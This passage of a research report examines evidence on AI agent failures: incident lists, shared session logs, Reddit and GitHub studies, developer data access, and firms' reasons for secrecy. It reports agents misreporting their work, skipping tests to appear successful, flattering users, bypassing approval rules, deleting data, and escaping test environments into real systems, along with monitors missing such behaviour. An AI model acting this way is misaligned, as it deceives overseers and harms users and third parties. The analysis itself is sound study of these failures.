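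A proportionate record would also leave small fields poorly understood. A field with 2% of reports would supply 20 of 1,000 cases. Even if those 20 were a random sample of the field's failures and none involved an irreversible payment, such payments could still make up as much as 14% of its failures, at the 95% confidence level. People who want to learn about rare but serious uses need to collect a larger share of cases from them than their share of use.

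### Which findings carry over to other fields?

Findings about how coding agents fail should carry over best to other agents, at least where the cause is an agent's access or instructions rather than code. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. They also describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent for general computer work, to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. In another case they describe, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An agent that pays invoices with a manager's permissions could bypass a similar rule.

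Failure rates for coding agents probably do not apply to agents in other fields, and it is unknown whether they would be too high or too low. Other agents may fail more often where their work is hard to test, or less often if firms give them simpler tasks and watch them closely. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Evidence from coding probably overstates how well people notice agents' failures in other fields. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still monitoring it. They could do so partly because software is easy to test before release. In fields where checking takes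 an expert, such as law, users with the same habits might miss more mistakes.

The record of coding-agent failures probably misses quiet failures too, because even programmers don't test everything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include a case in which the agent of Lovable, an app-building service, wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked. The fault shipped unnoticed in more than 170 apps.

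Evidence about reversibility also generalizes poorly from coding to other fields. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. If none of the software engineering calls were irreversible, the rate in other fields would be about 1.6%. At that rate, about 15% of ten-call runs would include at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly and independently. In practice they probably cluster, with a customer-service agent sending emails in nearly every run and a research assistant in almost none.

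## Whose failures appear in user reports and shared session logs?

Incident lists tend to contain startling failures. The incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew on include a coding assistant that deleted a company's database and a customer-support agent that invented a policy. People who work with agents every day mostly deal with smaller problems, such as an agent that ignores an instruction or keeps running without making progress. Chat logs, forum posts and bug reports record some of these problems. Three studies from 2026 used such records, and each found a different kind of failure to be the most common.

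### Coding sessions in which the developer objected

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 public code repositories. Of these, 14,789 were chats that users had saved as text files with a tool called SpecStory and published along with their code. The other 5,785 came from developers who chose to share their logs through Entire.io, which records sessions with agents run from the command line. The sample could not include private projects or people who use agents for work outside code repositories. Tang and colleagues say it also leans towards early adopters and under-represents weaker agents.

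A failure in this study is an episode in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected in the chat. A language model read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118. It rejected about 5,300 of the others because the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Some of these were surely not failures, since a model can flag work that the developer is happy with. Others may have been mistakes that the developer missed, or fixed by hand without comment.

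Silent rejection is probably common. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Entire.io sessions, which found that only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the developers' final versions. Developers discard code for many reasons, including a change of plan, but some of the discarded code must have disappointed them. The earlier analysis also found that users pushed back in 41% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, most of which come from the same collection. One episode can span several turns, and they excluded doubtful cases, but the gap is eightfold, so the count still depends heavily on what researchers call a failure.

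Some failures could not have met the definition, because a user who reads a wrong answer to a first request and closes the window never writes a second message in which to object. At least half of the 517 sessions with OpenAI's Codex contained no more than one message from the user.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
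| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Issued a malformed command | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several forms. Their order may also be wrong. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule but may quietly repair a small coding error. If developers objected to 80% of broken instructions and 30% of coding errors, there would have been about 48 broken instructions and 59 coding errors for every 100 recorded episodes, making coding errors more common.

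In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer and lost trust, for example when they had to repeat an instruction or check a false claim that the work was finished. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the developer said the agent's changes to a cloud login service destroyed user data.

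These figures are only partly reassuring, because Tang and colleagues credit developers with catching many mistakes before they spread, and an agent working with less supervision might not have that check. Session logs would also omit any damage discovered after the session ended.

Another of their results follows partly from how they define an episode. Among the 9% of episodes with a visible resolution, 91% needed the developer to push back first, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. An agent that repairs its own error before the developer says anything doesn't produce an episode, so these figures don't show that agents rarely correct themselves.

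### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. Three concern coding tools or the models behind them, and five concern agents and language models more broadly. Removing deleted and non-English posts left 163,487 posts by 82,951 users.

Mittal and colleagues looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, such as skipping failing tests so that its code appeared to pass. They excluded outages, general complaints, and pure limits of capability, such as an honest but unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug.

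A language model found 6,623 instances of such failures in 4,367 posts. Those posts are 2.7% of the total, but this isn't a failure rate because the other posts don't represent successful runs. The most common of the 23 categories was continuing without making progress (15.4% of instances), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected or agreed course (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%).

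The choice of communities affects these shares. The community for Claude users supplied 28% of all posts and 46% of those reporting a failure. A community for people who run models on their own computers supplied 30% of all posts and 13% of those reporting a failure. About 4.4% of posts in the first and 1.2% in the second therefore described a failure. Members of the second community may spend more time discussing models and hardware, so the difference doesn't show that Claude fails almost four times as often.

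Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that people choose whether to post and may prefer to describe unusual, frustrating or consequential experiences. Routine and subtle failures would then be under-represented. They therefore used Reddit to identify categories of failure, and separately surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure.

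| Failure | Share of Reddit instances | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Exposes information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Gives in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |

Across all 23 categories, the Reddit and survey rankings had almost no correlation (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). With so few categories and at most 17 answers for each, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation. The two measures also differ because the survey counted people who had ever encountered a failure, while one person on Reddit can report the same failure many times. Even so, using the Reddit shares to estimate what users commonly experience would give a badly wrong figure for flattery.

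Participants' memories were no better a guide to the failures they had experienced. Before showing the scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that qualified, and those examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned flattery, although most of the participants later asked about it said they had experienced it.

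Participants rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across categories. If they were right, user reports miss a larger share of serious failures than of trivial ones. However, many of these ratings came from people imagining a failure they had never experienced.

### Failures in papers and failures on GitHub

Researchers and developers can give very different answers to the same question. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. The GitHub search combined terms such as "agentic AI" with words such as "bug", "timeout" and "crash". It returned 5,313 distinct bug reports and proposed code changes, of which 467, from 229 repositories, contained at least one usable failure. To be included, a failure had to be public, match the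 search terms and come with enough detail for the study team to work out what had happened. The team counted each fault separately, so one bug report could supply several failures.

Failures of external tools and APIs made up 2.8% of the failures from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub. A typical case is an agent that sends a valid request to a service that is down. Planning failures were more common in papers (8.1%) than on GitHub (0.7%). A team's choice of source might therefore affect whether it works on its agent's planning or on the agent's connections to other software.

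This difference may have causes other than how often the failures occur. A failed request usually produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, whereas a poor plan often produces none. People also file bug reports hoping for a fix, and a maintainer can usually fix a broken connection more easily than a model's poor judgement. Researchers, by contrast, often study the agent's reasoning.

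Li and colleagues tested whether a few busy projects had caused the contrast. They focused on failures that arose while the agent was carrying out its plan, which made up 77% of the GitHub set and 31% of the failures from papers. The gap barely changed when they left out the ten largest repositories, or when they kept only papers that studied language-model agents empirically. The search terms made more difference, with these failures' share ranging from 51% to 89% across four groups of GitHub queries. Li and colleagues warn that their percentages describe what is visible in each source and should not be read as prevalence.

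Each study's rules also determine which category of failure can be the largest. External tool failures are the largest category in the GitHub set, but Mittal and colleagues would have excluded many of them as outages.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports for two command-line agents and two toolkits for building agents, suggests further reasons why some failures are prominent. It notes that crashes are easy to detect and that some attract many users' attention. One crash report for Google's Gemini CLI became the main entry for many duplicates. Counting the duplicates would show only how many people chose to report the crash. The study also suggests that users have little patience with agents that repeat the same step, because the repetition wastes tokens they pay for. That may help explain why running on without progress is the most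 common of the Reddit complaints.

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, examined 1,268 bugs from GitHub and two developer forums. The people who reported these bugs were building agents, so their problems often concern settings and code that an ordinary user never sees. The GitHub sample includes only closed reports and changes labelled as fixes, which leaves out problems that are still open. Islam and colleagues also observe that developers now often ask AI tools for help instead of posting in forums. The number of public posts could therefore fall even while failures increase.

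### How experience affects what users report

According to Anthropic's figures, new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A researcher who counted every interruption as a failure would conclude that the agent failed experienced users almost twice as often.

Anthropic offers other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, so new users could refuse a bad action without having to interrupt the agent. Experienced users more often let the agent run without approval. They may also have had a better sense of when to intervene, and may have set harder tasks.

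Many interruptions had nothing to do with failure. In a sample of 500,000, 7% came from users who already had enough help, another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

The comparison also depends on how many actions each turn contains. In its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that each prompt led to about 5 actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If the turns of new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times, reversing the per-turn order. This is only an illustration, because in the later study Anthropic rated people's command of the task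 at hand, not how long they had used the product.

Novices also give up more often. Of the novice sessions that ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure without a line of code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A user who quits may never type the objection that Tang and colleagues required. They rejected roughly 1,800 proposed episodes because the session had ended before the agent could finish, and some of those users may have given up.

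Users' behaviour can bias even a measure that doesn't require them to object. Anthropic's classifier treats pushback from the user as one sign of failure, so a novice who accepts a wrong answer makes the session look better than it was. Explicit thanks or confirmation can also count towards success. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may be because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

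Experience doesn't always lead to more reports. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had met a failure before rated it as less serious than people who hadn't did, and as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible did. Someone who has learned to work around a fault may notice it every time but no longer think it worth posting about.

### Who is missing

Office workers without a technical background hardly appear in these studies. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about using agents for research, writing and administrative work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and little activity. Their survey did not make up for this, since 45% of participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research. A payroll clerk whose agent makes a mistake is more likely to tell a colleague or the IT department than to file a bug report on GitHub.

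People who write in languages other than English are also scarce. Mittal and colleagues removed non-English posts, and Li and colleagues searched with English terms. Tang and colleagues did include sessions in Chinese and Japanese, probably because they searched for SpecStory's files rather than for particular words in the chats.

None of the three studies was designed to collect reports from people affected by an agent they didn't know about. One Reddit user described a support agent that was supposed to resolve customers' problems quickly and learned to mark them as resolved before the customers had confirmed it. The user had access to the agent's results, while the customers knew only that their problems remained. Another user was surprised when an agent revealed the names and reservation times of other customers, who may never have found out.

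Failures of agents that run unattended are also missing from these sources, because nobody is in the conversation to object. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity.

### What user records add to incident reports

Unlike incident databases, shared session logs include sessions where nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate a failure rate, at least for the people who shared their logs. Tang and colleagues found 13 episodes per 100 turns in sessions inside code editors, compared with 5 on the command line. They caution that the two groups used different agents for different tasks. People working in an editor may also follow each change more closely and so object more often.

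In the logs, when a session had at least one failure, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% after a session without any. Sessions from the same project are therefore not independent, so the 20,574 sessions provide less information than the same number from unrelated projects would.

User records also cover failures too small for the news. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes, of which an incident list restricted to damage that is hard to reverse would have included only 11. The logs preserve the exact request and response, so readers can often see how an episode began. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format instead of answering. That was easy to undo, but the same mistake could do far more harm if the agent had access to a live database.

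## How much can model developers see of their customers' agents?

Model developers process far more agent activity than users share publicly, but how much of it they can examine for failures depends on how each customer obtains the model and what the contract allows anyone to store.

### From whole sessions to nothing

Suppose an insurer's claims-processing agent runs on another company's model. The insurer's software sends the model a request containing instructions, the claim and the results of earlier steps. The model replies with text or a tool call, such as an order to pay $800, and the insurer's software carries out any tool call. The requests and replies pass through the model developer's servers only if the insurer buys the model directly from the developer.

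| How the customer gets the model | What the developer can examine |
|---|---|
| Developer's own product, ordinary terms | Whole sessions |
| Developer's API, ordinary terms | Separate requests and replies |
| Developer's API, zero data retention | Automated safety signals, but no stored content |
| Cloud reseller | Usually nothing, because the reseller keeps any stored data |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing |

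Developers see the most in their own products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, and its study of about 400,000 sessions covered about 235,000 people. But some firms use Claude Code under zero data retention, which means the provider agrees by contract not to store their inputs and outputs. Others run it through a cloud company, whose retention settings then apply.

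Anthropic can't reliably link tool calls from its public API into sessions. Each call it samples comes with the conversation up to that point, so an analyst can often tell what the agent was trying to do, but not what it did next. If an agent pays the wrong claimant and reverses the payment two calls later, a sample that includes only the first call will make the run look worse than it was.

Many firms buy models from a reseller such as Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, developers saw none of the data from Claude models on Bedrock before June 2026. Developers see less than they do through resellers when a firm downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it on its own computers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026),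 a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems escaping human control, concludes that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. Outsiders cannot access many of the most revealing traces, such as internal API logs, wherever the agents run.

### What an API log leaves out

Even a complete API log lacks facts an analyst needs to decide whether a run failed. For example, a claims handler may check every payment before the money moves without leaving any trace in the log. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its API had a human in the loop in some way. It calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic also acknowledges that customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

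The developer also cannot tell whether an action took effect. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were ever executed. It also could not separate real use from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations. A small number of tests can distort a count of serious failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are tests, and an apparent serious failure occurs in half of the tests and 0.1% of the real runs. The log would then contain about 60 apparent failures, 50 of them from tests.

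Privacy protections also hide rare uses. Anthropic's researchers could not read the sampled calls themselves, so Claude grouped similar ones into clusters. The system then dropped every cluster with too few distinct calls or customers, since describing what one customer does could reveal that customer's business. If the minimum were 20 customers, a cluster of 300,000 calls from 15 insurers would be dropped. A customer with an unusual agent can therefore be missing from the published clusters, however heavily it uses that agent.

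### Who stores the data now

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to accept 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs on every platform. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to later versions, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Other Claude models keep their earlier terms. For example, AWS (2026) offers Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock with zero data retention by default.

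At first, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their data to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the data itself and shares none of it with the model's developer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the same, and adds that data from Google Cloud customers stays with Google. But Google Cloud's documentation still requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic. That passage may be left over from the launch terms, so it is unclear whether Anthropic receives Google Cloud customers' Fable 5 data.

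| Model and route | What the provider stores | Who holds it | Who can be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Eligible customers, temporarily |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | Eligible customers, through 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Eligible customers |
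| OpenAI's closed models, on Bedrock | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS | Eligible customers, on request |
| Claude Fable and newer GPT models, on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google Cloud | Approved projects, for some models |

The companies restrict how the stored data may be used. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, software checks the stored Fable traffic for abuse, and AWS staff may review what it flags. Google Cloud allows logging of these models only for abuse monitoring.

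The temporary exemptions are meant to cover the period until customers move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began to roll out in autumn 2026. Under this system, customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software will still look for misuse, but it will send warnings directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Anthropic therefore may not gain access to these customers' records when the exemptions end.

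OpenAI still offers zero data retention to eligible API customers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it is adding automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's interactions. When a check raises an alert, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

### Why stored data don't yield a failure rate

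This kind of monitoring is a poor basis for counting failures. It screens for things like cyberattacks and stolen credentials, so it is unlikely to flag an agent that pays a claim twice. A study of ordinary failures would probably need customers' permission to use the data for a new purpose. Thirty days is also too short to cover some failures, such as the 60-day one Wu documented.

A few failures resemble misuse closely enough for the monitoring to catch them. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The company could calculate the number of such alerts per request, but without the content it couldn't check how many alerts were false, and it would know even less about the failures that triggered no alert.

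The customers who avoid retention are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 organisations in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, and consulted every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Many of the customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that store their data. If 60% of runs left records and failed 1% of the time, while the other 40% left none and failed 3%, the overall failure rate would be 1.8%, but even a perfect analysis of the stored records would give 1%.

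### What developers found in their own logs

Developers have much fuller records of their own tests and internal use. Even there, failures can go unnoticed for months. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered another company's live systems. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

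Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting the search, but the earliest dated from April, about three months before the search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic says it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The first search also missed some relevant transcripts, including some from a fourth incident in January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

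Because Anthropic knows how many records it searched, these results come closer to a failure rate than any public incident list, but the rate depends heavily on which records are counted. Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500 runs. Dividing all seven runs in the four incidents by the number of transcripts in the wider search gives about 1 in 69 million. Many of those transcripts probably came from work with no access to outside systems, so the first figure is the better guide to what happens when access is possible. However, it comes from tests in which Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target and had switched off the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about an insurer's agent.

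The wider search had a severity threshold, so it did not rule out milder failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several that the company considers much less serious. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. This makes its judgement of severity harder for outsiders to check.

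Live monitoring can cut the time it takes to discover a failure from months to minutes. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended after another two and a half hours. But discovery times exist only for failures that somebody discovered. If a monitor caught half of all failures within 15 minutes and nobody noticed the rest, every recorded discovery time would be 15 minutes or less.

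Anthropic has tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents from its own evaluations. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led them to treat the model as working in a simulation.

METR also assessed Anthropic's monitoring when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

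Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR states that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. Still, if the public evidence makes monitoring look stronger than it is, outsiders will read too much into a developer's statement that it found few failures.

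### What the deploying firm can see

The insurer can find out whether a payment went through, whether a claims handler reversed it and whether the customer complained a month later. It can also keep records that the developer lacks. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes how this works for agents built on Salesforce, a platform for managing customer relations. Salesforce replaces names and other sensitive details with placeholders before it sends a request to an outside model, and the model's provider deletes the exchange after replying. The customer can keep an audit trail with the original request, the reply and the user's feedback. Shrivastava and Gupta relied on the companies' own descriptions and did not test the systems.

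A user's rejection of a reply is useful evidence of failure, and in this arrangement only the customer has it. But a single firm may have too few runs to notice a rare problem. If a fault affects 1 run in 10,000 and a firm has 5,000 runs a year, it has about a 61% chance of seeing no case that year. A developer with full records from 1,000 such firms would expect about 500 cases. A developer that can see its customers' runs is therefore better placed to recognise a pattern, even though each firm has better evidence about its own runs.

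Firms also can't count the failures of agents they don't know they have. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Those figures cover AI tools in general, so they don't show how common unapproved agents are. Canale and Soulis also cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' set-ups. About half had at least one server that connects agents to outside tools, and the vendor found some that were missing from the firm's central inventory.

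An employer's usual checks miss many of these agents. Network logs may record an encrypted connection to a shared web service, but not which program opened it. The logs also miss laptops outside the office network and models that run entirely on the employee's machine. Software inventories list installed products, so they can miss an agent written as a short script that needs no installation. If the employee uses a personal account with a model developer, the developer may have a record of the whole session while the employer has none.

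Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that combines evidence from running programs, settings and network connections. In tests on a single computer, it found each of 12 artificial agents in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran occasionally. The detector never reads content, so a firm that finds an unapproved agent this way still has no record of what the agent did or how often it failed.

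## Why do firms keep their agents' failures to themselves?

A firm that discovers an agent's failure usually has more to lose than to gain by publishing it. There is little direct evidence about motives, because firms that keep failures secret seldom explain why. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents involving AI, found that developers and users of AI report too few incidents themselves. There seems to be no research on whether some motives, such as legal privilege and free-riding, apply to agents, so the case for them rests on how courts and markets generally work and on experience with cyberattacks.

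### Two failures that leaked

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes, and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. The Financial Times got the story from four unnamed people and published it in February 2026.

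Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption involving Amazon's AI tools.

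A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI had not caused it.

Both accounts of the December outage could be true. An agent may have made a damaging change that was possible only because a person's permissions were too broad. But if a firm files such an event under user error, anyone who searches its records for agent failures will miss it.

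The other leak came from Meta. An engineer there used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, wrote in March 2026 that the agent posted its advice without approval, and that sensitive company and user data became visible to employees not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

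The OECD's monitor then listed the story as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). The entry adds that the exposure lasted about two hours. Its automated explanation refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but The Information had described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, which is a publicly available agent. Outsiders who know about a failure only from press reports can't easily correct such details.

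Amazon and Meta had already investigated the failures and written them up internally when they leaked. Both are also large technology companies that many reporters cover. A claims handler at a regional insurer may never speak to a journalist, so leaks probably over-represent firms like Amazon and Meta.

### Liability and legal privilege

A candid incident report may state what failed, when the firm discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Suppose an insurer records in March that its agent underpays a certain kind of claim, and fixes the fault in June. A customer underpaid in May could use the March report to argue that the insurer already knew of the fault.

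Keeping failures secret also carries legal risks. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the US Federal Trade Commission could act against a company suspected of misrepresenting its AI's safety by concealing known weaknesses. A firm that makes few public claims about its agent probably faces less of this risk.

Legal privilege gives firms another reason to keep an investigation private. In the United States, courts generally can't force a client to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose was to get legal advice. After a cyberattack, firms often have their lawyers hire technical investigators, hoping that privilege will cover the findings. A firm could do the same after an agent fails. Sharing the findings with outsiders can forfeit the protection, so lawyers may advise against it even when it would help others.

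Legal privilege covers communications rather than the underlying facts, so the insurer could publish a short account of what its agent did. But it would have to decide that the benefit was worth the risk of being sued.

### Reputation and share price

Reid and colleagues cite reputational concerns as a reason agent failures go unreported and mainly dramatic ones surface. For listed companies, a damaged reputation can also lower the share price. Research on cyberattacks offers some evidence for these concerns. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) cite studies in which security breach announcements moved share prices, and others in which firms under-reported attacks that outsiders could observe by other means.

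In classical economic models, investors suspect that a silent firm is hiding bad news, which gives firms an incentive to disclose. This incentive is weaker when investors don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose.

Suppose a share is worth $100 if a firm's agents have had no serious failure and $80 if they have had one, and investors believe that 10% of firms have had one. If all of those firms stay silent, investors can't identify them and value every firm at $98 a share. A firm that disclosed its failure would lose $18 a share. If investors instead knew that every firm had had a failure, and were unsure only how bad each one was, firms with mild failures would gain by describing them. Outsiders rarely know that a firm's agent has failed, so the first case is probably more realistic.

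### Contracts, attackers and free riders

Contracts can stop a firm from publishing an account of a failure even when it wants to. An insurer may buy the AI agent that handles its claims from a software vendor, which buys access to a model from a developer. Agreements between such firms often restrict what each may reveal about the others' products, so the insurer may need several companies' consent to publish a useful account. A settlement with a harmed customer may also require both sides to stay silent.

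Organisations affected by a failure may also want secrecy, as some did when Anthropic described unintended actions its models had taken on their websites. Employees who want to speak out have limited protection. According to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but a claims handler at an insurer would have to rely on other laws.

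Firms may also worry that details of a failure will help attackers. If a certain phrase makes a shop's agent issue refunds, a public report that quotes the phrase invites fraud. The 23 experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues raised this risk, as well as the risk of attacks on the reporting process itself. Someone who stole a file of unrepaired flaws, for example, would know which agents to target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that firms could share anonymised or combined reports with trusted peers.

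The worry that outsiders could exploit a flaw is a good reason to delay reporting it until it is fixed, but a weaker reason to hide ordinary accidents. For example, a report that an agent confused a test database with a live one gives an outsider little to exploit.

Even if a firm could safely publish its agents' failures, most of the benefits would go to other firms, because it can already learn from those failures without telling anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeats, revealing new risks and helping insurers estimate risks among the uses of incident information.

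In an invented example of this free-rider problem, each of 100 firms has one failure that the others could learn from. Reporting it costs the firm $200,000 in legal work and lost business, and saves each of the other 99 firms $5,000. If all of them report, each firm pays $200,000 and saves $495,000, for a net gain of $295,000. But whatever the others do, a single firm is $200,000 better off if it stays silent. If every firm stays silent for that reason, they all miss out on the $295,000 gain.

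### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often publicly known AI incidents appear in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations they couldn't identify with confidence, or no named organisation.

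For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
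| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies therefore wrote a good deal about AI risk without mentioning what had happened. Their general warnings covered both the technology and the type of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice might have warned investors about chatbots or about physical safety, but not about the two together.

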